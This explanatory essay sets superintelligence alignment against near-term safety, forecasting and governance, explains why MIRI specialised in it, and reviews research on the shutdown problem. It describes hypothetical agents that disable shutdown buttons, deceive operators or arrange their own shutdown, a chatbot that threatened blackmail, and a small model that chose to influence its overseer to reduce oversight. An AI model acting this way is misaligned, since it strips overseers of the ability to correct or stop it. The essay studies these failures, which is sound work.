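# Aligning superintelligence and near-term AI safety: why some researchers specialise in the long-run technical problem

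## What is superintelligence alignment, and how does it differ from other work on AI safety?

Superintelligence alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend when those systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. It is one part of AI safety, which also includes work on current AI products, forecasting and policy. The worry behind it predates most of that field. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces it at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

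A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than the best humans in practically every field, which rules out programs such as AlphaGo that beat everyone at a single game. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher bar. It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report specifies 2010 because experts with later technology could build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

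Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Developers align today's models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This requires judges who can tell good work from bad. Anyone can check whether a summary of a two-page letter is fair, but hardly anyone could find a flaw that a cleverer programmer had hidden in half a million lines of code. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies this as the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence, since people may be unable to supervise or evaluate a system far more capable than themselves.

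### Four kinds of work

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, an early Future of Life Institute guide for grant applicants, divided the field into short-term research, long-term research, forecasting and policy. This division is still useful, though the categories need better names.

Near-term AI safety is work on the failures, misuse and harms of AI systems that exist or are about to be released. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan describe this text as a way for people to watch for scheming and deception. A researcher doing this work might spend a day giving a new model several hundred tasks and comparing its written reasoning with what it then did.

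Forecasters estimate when AI of a given level of capability will exist and how it will arrive. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), and found that most had expected slower progress than occurred. Their daily work is to take an old prediction, find out what happened, and decide how far off it was.

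AI governance covers the laws, treaties, company rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, also writing for the DeepMind Institute, assess eleven policies for managing economic disruption from advanced AI. Someone doing this work might spend a day on a single policy, working out who would pay, who would gain, and what would happen if the disruption came before the legislation.

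Day-to-day research on superintelligence alignment is rather different from other work on AI safety. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) starts from an agent that optimises for something other than what its human user wants. Let H(a) be the value of an action a to the human and A(a) its value to the agent. The agent picks the action b that maximises A, and the human's regret is the shortfall, max H(a) − H(b). A weak agent can do little, so the regret may be negligible, but the paper's concern is that it becomes severe as the agent becomes superintelligent. The paper proposes changing the rules of the agent's interaction with the human, rather than the agent's utility, so that an agent pursuing its own ends still serves the human's. Researchers look for ways the stronger party could exploit the rules, then fix the rules. They can do this with pencil and paper, years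 before any such agent exists.

These jobs overlap. Shah and Dragan study present models, but deception is also what people fear most from later ones. The Future of Life Institute's survey, which drew in part on the technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same four headings for short-term and long-term research: verification, validity, security and control. It summarises control as "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" That question is about handing the wheel back to a person in the case of a self-driving car, and about corrigibility in the case of a much more capable system. A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown and has no incentive to resist or provoke them.

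### Ability and aim

An AI system can fail its users because it is unable to do what they want, or because it is able to but does something else. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes between capabilities, which determine what a system could do, and propensities, which indicate whether it would use those capabilities in ways that undermine human control. The mathematician Olle Häggström bases his case for catastrophic risk on the same distinction in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). One premise is that people can build machines vastly superior to humans at whatever it takes to gain power, and another is that such machines may develop goals of their own unless someone ensures that they don't. Either premise could be false even if the other is true.

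The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as an AI system's propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Its example is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The chatbot probably could not have done these things very well, but the message was still an example of misalignment because nobody had intended it. According to the report, it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

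Not everyone uses the word this way, and the difference has practical consequences. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals under the one name:

| Ideal | An AI system is misaligned if... | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | its output falls short of the most competent output | a model makes up facts |
| Social judiciousness | it creates, perpetuates or worsens harmful trends in society | a recommender system polarises its audience |
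| Takeover avoidance | it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world | a future system hides its objective until nobody can stop it |

A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, meets the ideal of task reliability but may fail to meet that of social judiciousness. Progress on one ideal can also count as a setback on another. A model that makes up fewer facts is more reliable and spreads less misinformation. But Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover may object to this improvement unless it is accompanied by specific countermeasures, because a model that knows facts more accurately, including facts about its own situation, is better able to scheme against its overseers if it has the wrong aim.

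Superintelligence alignment is closest to takeover avoidance. A superintelligence outdoes the best humans in practically every field, so it has few failures of ability left to correct, and its safety depends almost entirely on its aims. The one alternative to getting those aims right is to contain a system whose aims are wrong. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats alignment with the developer as sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong enough safety measures might contain an unaligned system. Researchers disagree about whether any measures would be strong enough for a highly capable system.

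### Why "near-term versus long-term" is a poor label

People commonly call present-day problems "near-term" and superintelligence "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed published uses of these words and found that they mixed several distinctions, sometimes within one pair of definitions. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. These definitions don't clearly classify a much more advanced AI that arrives next year.

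This confusion has sidetracked actual debates. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was imminent. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk now, but the focus on dates kept them from discussing that disagreement.

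In place of the two labels Prunkl and Whittlestone propose four dimensions, each of them a spectrum.

AI safety research varies in the capabilities of the systems it studies, from current AI systems to much more advanced ones. The work on debates is far towards the advanced end, because its agent is more capable than the human it is supposed to serve.

Researchers differ on whether to look mostly at AI's immediate impacts on society or at possible impacts much further into the future. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest, for example, studying whether injustices from today's algorithms could leave lasting and irreversible inequality. This project concerns both present software and distant consequences, which is probably why a field divided only into near-term and long-term work neglected it.

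AI safety researchers can choose to work on issues that are relatively certain and well understood or on more speculative ones. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of bias in facial recognition is an example of the first kind, because a researcher can count the errors.

Approaches to AI safety differ in extremity, which is whether they consider impacts at all scales or prioritise those that may be particularly large. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* focuses on large impacts, surveying published threat models to identify the capabilities an AI would need before people could lose control of it.

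Capabilities and impacts both concern time horizons. Certainty and extremity better explain why a researcher picks a problem. People tend to know least about the largest possible harms, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is the main thing dividing the field. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, made the best-known statement of the sceptical view when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Moral views also matter. Someone who prioritises the worst-off members of society may choose to work on fairness whatever they think about superintelligence.

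On this map, capability alone defines superintelligence alignment. Most people who work on it are also concerned with extreme impacts. Their projects vary considerably in certainty, and the definition doesn't specify a date.

### How close the matter stands

Häggström proposed in 2024 that the field drop the words "near-term" and "long-term", because estimates of when advanced AI will arrive had become too short for them to make sense. The most respected analysis of 2020, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. By 2024, many estimates were under ten years.

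The evidence as of late 2026 supports Häggström. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do work that recently took specialists months or that no specialist had managed. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups. AI also translated Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws that could let a local user gain higher privileges, and drafted the patches. These systems are superhuman in many respects, but they are not general enough to count as superintelligence, and their most impressive runs are expensive.

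Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. They multiply yearly growth rates of 1.5 for hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, then round the product of 11.25 down to 10. How much this will improve AI capabilities is much less certain. If each new ability needs exponentially more compute, progress will only be steady, and Genewein and colleagues accept that the current approach may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

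Demis Hassabis, who founded the company that became Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. Earlier in 2026 he expected it in three to five years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Kanchwala's October report on the interview, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He proposes a severe test, which is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity.

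Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, uses a finer scale. As The Decoder reports it, "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI", which would follow three to six years later, can also achieve exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory, and superintelligence comes after that. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Hassabis's AGI resembles Legg's full AGI, so their similar-sounding forecasts refer to milestones several years apart. On Legg's spacing, full AGI would arrive in the early 2030s.

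OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Legg disagreed, doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, and kept to his forecast of a 50% chance by 2028. All four have a commercial stake in the subject, and their claims concern roughly human-level systems. Progress from there to superintelligence could be quick if AI takes over much of AI research and speeds it up, or it could stall. Even so, Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, describes the study of what lies beyond AGI as already moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and questions of governance.

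A problem can therefore concern systems far more capable than any in existence and still be only years away. That makes it harder to leave superintelligence alignment to later generations, but it does not show why anyone should specialise in it. Shorter timelines also make forecasts more useful and laws more urgent, and the models already in use need monitoring. Researchers and money are scarce, and a person who can design rules for a debate with a stronger agent could probably do one of these other three jobs well.

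## Why did some researchers choose to specialise in it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, committed itself to this one problem earlier than almost anyone and published its reasons along the way. It had once run a public conference and training in rational thinking alongside its research, but by April 2013 it had handed both to other organisations. MIRI (2013) told supporters that it would now do less outreach and shift its research towards mathematics.

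Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director at the time, thought the rest of the field mattered too. In a footnote to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), he acknowledged forecasting and political challenges, as well as technical ones with nearer-term systems, but wrote that MIRI "has chosen to specialize" in aligning superintelligence. MIRI was a tiny organisation that raised about $1.2 million in 2014 and had four full-time technical researchers by March 2015, up from one.

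### The argument in six steps

MIRI's argument is spread over several texts. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, describe the danger and the research that might reduce it. Muehlhauser (2015), in *MIRI’s New Technical Research Agenda*, condenses their reasons for choosing particular problems. Nate Soares, who became director in June 2015, then explained in a post for MIRI, "What Sets MIRI Apart?", why other people were leaving these problems alone. In order, the steps are:

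1. Barring a catastrophe, AI research will eventually produce systems much more capable than people.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A superintelligence whose goals differ from people's will therefore have incentives, by default, to take resources that people use, to deceive its operators and to resist correction.
3. Tests alone cannot establish that such a system is safe, because it may find strategies that the testers never imagined. Its designers also need a theory of why it should behave well.
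4. Ordinary AI research may not produce this theory in time, since rough methods that nobody fully understands may be enough to build the system.
5. Researchers can make progress on parts of the theory now, before anyone knows what design a superintelligence will have.
6. Hardly anyone is doing so, and the incentives in industry and universities make it unlikely that many will start.

So some people with the right skills should work on the theory full time, starting now.

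Soares and Fallenstein support the claim about testing with a small experiment. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program repeatedly varied its best designs so far. One design generated no signal of its own but used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from nearby computers. A simulated board containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this trick, and the search was far cruder than a superintelligence would be. Still, the experimenters discovered the trick by examining the result. Testing fails badly only if a flaw stays hidden until it is dangerous, so the claim about testing depends on the claim about deception.

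The prediction that capability would run ahead of theory has held up. In a 2015 essay on MIRI's approach, Soares observed that researchers were improving neural networks without a theory of why they worked so well, and the far more capable networks of 2026 are still only partly understood. The reason for doing pure theory is weaker now. Soares and Fallenstein chose it partly because nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human system, which made most other alignment work "difficult if not impossible" to begin. Researchers now have many powerful systems to study, though not superintelligent ones, so a newcomer can choose to run experiments instead.

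The argument depends little on dates. Soares wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015 that his 90% range for the arrival of advanced AI was "maybe 5 to 80 years". He and Fallenstein expected their theory to be useful at either end of that range. They accepted that it might prove irrelevant, but argued that starting early was wiser than trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. This is a good reason only if the researchers would otherwise have done something less valuable, and the six steps do not establish that.

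### Choosing a problem

MIRI dealt with this partly by being selective about what it worked on. Muehlhauser lists three tests.

A problem qualifies if people cannot delegate it to future AI systems with roughly human-level ability. Such a system would have an incentive to improve its own machine vision, because seeing better helps with almost any goal. But if its builders gave it the wrong preferences, it may have no incentive to correct them.

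The problem also had to be tractable at the time, which mostly meant doing mathematics on simplified cases. Muehlhauser compares this to Butler Lampson's toy models of covert channels, which are routes not designed for communication that programs can use to leak information. Lampson studied them two decades before anyone observed one in the wild.

Finally, the problem must be uncrowded, so that an extra researcher makes a real difference.

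Corrigibility passes all three tests. If an AI has incentives to deceive its programmers, nobody can safely ask it to fix its own deceptiveness. Mathematicians can start on a toy version of the problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Almost nobody was working on the problem. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, cited two papers on it and said there was "not a lot more".

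Soares and Fallenstein call program verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs. They leave it out of their research agenda because a lively community was already studying it. It would probably also fail the delegation test, because even an untrustworthy AI could do much of the work. People needn't trust whoever wrote a proof if they can trust the program that checks it, though they would still need to decide what to prove.

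MIRI therefore excluded a problem it considered essential. Its tests identify work where one more person would change the outcome, but they are a poor guide to how much the problem matters. Their results can also go out of date. MIRI (2014) estimated that perhaps fewer than five researchers worldwide worked full time on what it then called Friendly AI, and a field that small stops being uncrowded once a few dozen people are persuaded to join it.

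The delegation test is the most debatable of the three. Soares and Fallenstein themselves raise the obvious objection that people could build a system that makes good enough decisions, restrict it to areas where they trust it, and let it work out a better theory. They reply that people must first understand what they are delegating. Someone who knows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can ask a machine for faster approximations to it, but someone who has never heard of probability can only ask for good ways to change one's mind, and would struggle to judge the answer.

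In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a revised version of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) still allow that early smarter-than-human systems could do much of the remaining work if people have enough reason to trust the systems' research. On this view, people need to solve only enough of the problem to build one reliable system, though nobody knew how much that was.

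Both versions of the agenda also require, as Muehlhauser's summary does not, that the research help people align AI in particular and not just build it. MIRI's own topics met this requirement imperfectly. One of them was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. A good theory of it would probably make AI more capable as well as easier to understand. When a forum reader asked about this danger, Soares accepted the risk. He would rather have ten years and systems with solid foundations than twenty years and systems built from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

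### Solvable in principle

In "What Sets MIRI Apart?" Soares sorted open problems into two classes. People know how to solve Class 1 problems in principle but struggle to solve them with a realistic amount of computing power. They could not solve Class 2 problems even with unlimited computing power, because they cannot yet write down what the computer should do.

Chess was once a Class 2 problem. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the previous move. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper described a method. The program lists every legal move from the current position, every reply to each of those, and so on until every line of play has ended in a win (+1), a draw (0) or a loss (−1). It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest value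 among the positions one move later if it is the program's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's. The program then plays the move that leads to the highest value.

Searching the full tree of moves would produce perfect chess, but the tree is far too big for any computer to build. By MIRI's count, another 46 years passed before Deep Blue, a practical program, beat the world champion. Deep Blue relied on shortcuts, but its designers could say exactly what those shortcuts approximated.

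Soares's example of a problem still in Class 2 is to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Programmers would know what to write if the task were instead to get a high score from an indestructible box. The computer would treat every possible program as a theory of the box and discard those that contradicted the evidence. It would then use the remaining theories, giving more weight to simpler ones, to predict which actions would score best. Because there is no such score for diamond, the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. Nobody knew how to write a program, however slow, that could do this and still find the atoms after learning that they are made of smaller particles.

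According to Soares, this also explained why the field was empty. Companies are suited to Class 1 problems, which lead to products within a few years. Academics more often extend an existing theory than create one, and those in AI had learned to make modest promises after their field over-promised and under-delivered more than once. When he described MIRI's work to people in industry, some called the questions important, some thought the tools were impossible to get, and some asked why he thought anyone needed them.

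Soares was replying to potential donors during a fundraiser, and he gave too little weight to the people who doubted the need for his tools. A field can be equally empty whether researchers have incentives to work on other problems or have looked at this one and concluded that it is a poor route to the goal.

Chess is also a rather favourable example, because its rules are fixed and the board contains everything that matters. Engineers who built bridges and aircraft knew the basic physics but still needed long experimentation to learn how materials and air behave. A reader commenting on *MIRI's Approach* objects that unlimited computing power might make the problem harder. A computer that could predict the distant future in full would face so many possible worlds that nobody could define sensible values over all of them, whereas a small model might be manageable.

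Soares and Fallenstein concede that practice has often come before theory, but argue that theory should come first where mistakes could cost lives. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that there is a theory to find. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) call this style of research one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

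### Who controls it, and whether anyone can

In his 2017 talk, Soares discussed questions the press tends to ask, such as what happens if the wrong people build smarter-than-human AI first, and how it will affect employment and the distribution of wealth. He called these questions important but argued that they become relevant only if someone can bring general AI systems up to a minimum level of reliability and safety. Until then, he said, developers will produce equally bad outcomes whether their intentions are good or bad. He asked his audience to imagine a box that accepts any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the function's output extremely large. He said he knew how to use such a box to cause a random catastrophe, but not how to do any good with it.

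Rough numbers help to test this argument. Let a be the chance that developers can make the system do what they intend, and g the chance that whoever controls it intends something good. A good outcome requires both, so its chance is a × g. If a is 0.02 and g is 0.5, raising g by 0.1 adds 0.002 to the chance of a good outcome, while raising a by 0.1 adds 0.05, which is 25 times as much. If a is 0.8 and g is 0.2, raising g by 0.1 adds four times as much as raising a by 0.1. The benefit of raising either factor depends on the other in the same way, so this dependence alone can't put the technical problem first, and Soares's conclusion rests on his belief that a is close to zero.

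Even with a low a, the technical work does not have to be done first. People benefit from a pension only if they reach old age, but they have to pay into it decades earlier. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into about a decade. If they are right, a society that waits for a technical solution before considering who should control the technology may have very little time left to decide.

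The two factors also affect each other. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, points out that safety is expensive and its benefits are shared, so no single developer has enough reason to pay for it. A government that requires spending on safety, or a company that refuses to spend, changes the odds that anyone solves the technical problem or uses the solution.

In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano works out how far technical and political solutions can replace each other. He compares the cost of a safe system with that of the cheapest system, safe or not, that can do the same task. If the two cost the same, nobody gains by choosing the unsafe one, and society hardly needs to coordinate. If the unsafe system is ten times as productive, even a small investment in it could multiply its share of influence by 30 to 1,000 in a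 decade (1,000 is roughly a doubling every year). Christiano thinks society has a good chance of coping with a 10% gap but is unlikely to cope with a tenfold one.

The most valuable technical progress therefore takes safe systems from about 10% of the efficiency of unsafe ones to about 90%. Going from 0.001% to 1% achieves little, because no likely political effort could make up the rest. Going from 90% to 100% isn't essential either, because modest regulation or informal agreement among researchers might be enough. Christiano concludes that both kinds of work are valuable and that his model does not justify concentrating on either. The exception he makes is a very fast takeoff, where the first developer could be so far ahead that even an inefficient safe system would be good enough.

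Soares's position in 2015 was milder than the later talk suggests. In his forum discussion, he described two routes to a good outcome, an aligned AI or a very large amount of global coordination. He called the technical route only "slightly more promising" and strongly supported work on coordination.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim "we should specialise in aligning superintelligence" can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that this is the world's most important problem, that it is a distinct problem, or that particular people are well placed to work on it.

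MIRI claimed that the problem was the most important, writing in April 2014 that a failure to solve it would make humanity's other efforts "moot". MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013) bases the case on philosopher Nick Beckstead's thesis that what matters most is how the very long-run future goes, and presents the argument as a sketch for discussion. To accept the claim, one must believe that the far future carries most of the moral weight, that superintelligence will largely determine it, and that alignment research improves the odds more than anything else the same people could do. Many thoughtful people reject at least one of these beliefs.

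Showing that the problem is distinct requires much less. It is distinct if ordinary work on existing systems would leave it unsolved, as Soares argued by comparing rockets with aeroplanes. Whether he was right is an empirical question that doesn't depend on anyone's moral views. Even if the problem is distinct, working on it may not be a good use of a researcher's career.

The claim about particular people rests on comparative advantage, an economist's term for being the one who gives up least by doing a job. Suppose a mathematician can produce either six useful theorems or three useful policy briefs in a year, and a lawyer either one theorem or two briefs. The mathematician is better at both, but gives up only half a brief for each theorem, while the lawyer gives up two. If a brief is worth one and a half theorems, the mathematician should still prove theorems (worth 6, against 4.5 for briefs)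 and the lawyer should write briefs (3, against 1). So somebody can have good reason to specialise in alignment even if they believe that each piece of policy work is worth more than each piece of alignment work. But if a brief is worth more than two theorems, both should write briefs.

MIRI relied heavily on this kind of reasoning. In his essay on MIRI's approach, Soares wrote that it selected its researchers for mathematics and computer science rather than "forecasting expertise or political acumen". *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most outreach and strategy to groups such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. The universities had prestige that MIRI could not match. Good strategy research was also hard to buy because very few people could do it. A mathematician, however, could quickly grasp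 a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries. MIRI reported in 2013 that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, had commented on one of its draft results within hours.

This is decent evidence that MIRI was better at mathematics than at politics, but weaker evidence that it was the best place to do the mathematics. MIRI was judging its own advantage, in a field with fewer than five full-time members, and it later strengthened that advantage through its hiring. It also chose its research partly to attract people. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "I guess so" when Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead that funder, suggested that MIRI wanted both to do useful work and to attract the right community of people.

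A narrow specialism can also be worth funding even when its assumptions are probably wrong. A comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who compares research to an investment portfolio. She argues that MIRI's work is useful because it relies on a combination of assumptions that no other group is exploring. Her argument supports keeping a few such researchers, but it weakens as more are added.

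Comparative advantage mattered more to MIRI's decision than the three tests did. When a forum reader asked in 2015 which work on existential risk was most neglected, Soares answered policy and international coordination. If uncrowdedness had been the only test, MIRI should have moved into politics. But in 2015 it had a handful of people who were good at mathematics, and it expected other organisations to handle the politics. It eventually did move into politics, after a research push that, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, had "largely failed".

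## What do the specialists study, and what have they found?

Specialists at MIRI and elsewhere have obtained definite results, many of them theorems, though MIRI's research push did not produce a way to align a superintelligence. The most developed work concerns how to build an AI that lets people shut it down. Other researchers study how to reason about unresolved mathematical questions, and how to find information that a neural network has learned but that does not appear in its output.

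### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) reduced the problem of correcting an AI to its simplest case, a button that tells the agent to stop. They wanted a model small enough to analyse mathematically, and did not expect anyone to fit such a button to a real superintelligence. They looked for a utility function (the score an agent tries to maximise) with five properties. The agent should shut down when asked, have no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed, have no incentive to cause it to be pressed, ensure that any new agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise carry out its normal task.

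Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the agent, suspension is worth 0, and the operators will press the button with probability 0.5. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it disables the button, which reduces its total by 0.1, it is sure to finish and gets 9.9. It therefore disables the button, although its goal contains nothing about survival.

An obvious fix is to reward the agent for stopping. The table shows its expected score for three sizes of reward, with the best option in bold.

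| Payment when someone presses the button | Leave the button alone | Disable it (cost 0.1) | Press it (cost 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **9.9** | −0.1 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 11 | 9.9 | **11.9** |

If the agent gets a reward of 10 when its button is pressed, it leaves the button alone. A reward of 12 makes the agent press the button itself, and an agent that couldn't reach the button might do something harmful to make its operators press it. With these numbers, the safe rewards run from 9.8 to 10.2, and the range narrows as the agent loses less by tampering. The right reward also changes with how much the agent can get from its task. If the agent finds a way to make its task worth 50 and the reward is still 10, it gets 30 for leaving the button alone and 49.9 for disabling it.

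Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a payment that adjusts itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives its ordinary score U_N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives a score for shutting down properly, U_S, plus a correction:

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

The correction makes the two cases equally valuable to the agent, whatever it does first. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down on request and will not give up even a little to change the chance that the button is pressed.

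Unfortunately, the agent also has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose the button decays without upkeep. The agent gets a utility of 9.9 if it maintains the button and 10 if it doesn't, whether or not anyone presses it, so it lets the button decay. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will give up its ability to shut down for any gain in its ordinary task, however small the gain and however much harm a failed shutdown would do. In their example, an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

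The compensation has this effect because it makes the agent behave as if it were certain that nobody will ever press the button. Soares pointed out in his Google talk that such an agent would approve an update that removed all mention of the button as dead code.

The compensated agent can also gain by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. It could instead first build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score in the unpressed case would rise to 10, and the compensation would rise to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads any more likely.

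Soares and colleagues considered penalising deception and tampering directly, but rejected this because an agent that gains by misleading its programmers will search for methods that the definition of "deception" misses. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They also found a tension between two of their requirements, since it is unclear how much of its normal task an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors obedient. An agent that preserved its shutdown button at all costs might spend its whole budget checking and rechecking it. They left the problem "wide-open".

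### An agent with no preference about when it stops

The philosopher Elliott Thornley noticed that the theorems about shutdown all assume the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between two options, the slightest improvement to one makes it prefer that one. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. People's preferences are often incomplete too. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they like mint better with chips.

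Thornley wants an agent that has no preference between a short run of operation and a long one, however much either is improved. It can have ordinary preferences between runs of the same length, such as for more money in its user's bank account.

From this and some further conditions, he proves that the agent will act as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. It scores an action by adding up the action's value for each possible length of run, ignoring how likely each length is. In the worked example, leaving the button alone is worth 0 if the operators press it and 10 if they don't, for a total of 10. Disabling it is worth −0.1 and 9.9, for a total of 9.8, so the agent leaves the button alone. Nobody has to calculate a compensating reward. The rule only compares actions that leave the same lengths possible, so disabling the button must have some chance of failing.

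The same sum implies that it would not give up 0.1 to stop the button from decaying. Thornley aims for less than Soares and colleagues did, and sets aside the repair of safety measures. But his agent has one advantage over the compensated agent, which is that it still gives weight to the runs in which a shutdown signal arrives, so it can have a reason to stay able to respond.

Thornley's proposed agent, which is designed not to resist shutdown, is also reckless. In one example, it can earn $1 for its user legally, with a 99% chance of avoiding shutdown and earning another $100. Or it can steal $2, with a 1% chance of avoiding shutdown and earning the $100. The legal option brings in $100 on average and stealing brings in $3. The agent steals anyway, because $2 is better than $1 whether or not it is shut down afterwards. Thornley replies that the operators can then shut it down, retrain it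 not to steal and try again, which they couldn't do with an agent that resisted. This is a good reply when the agent has only stolen $2, but it is a poor one if the reckless act is irreversible.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tried to train neural networks in this way. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed shutdown. Each agent played the same grid 32 times with no memory of earlier rounds, and received less reward for choosing a game length it had already chosen disproportionately often. An agent with no memory can do well under this rule only by choosing the length at random.

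On new grids, these agents scored about 0.75 for varying the length of the game, where 1 means an even split, while agents with ordinary training scored 0. The new agents were also 11% to 18% better at collecting the coins available in the game length they had chosen.

The team then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of similar grids. They tested it with 100 prompts in which it could gain more by influencing a human overseer, but doing so would reduce oversight. The model with ordinary training chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the model with the new training did so 47% of the time. This is a big drop, but there were only two options, so a model that had merely learned to choose at random would score about 50%. Thornley argues that ignoring the probability of each length when outcomes are uncertain is what makes an agent safe.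 Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether their agents do this.

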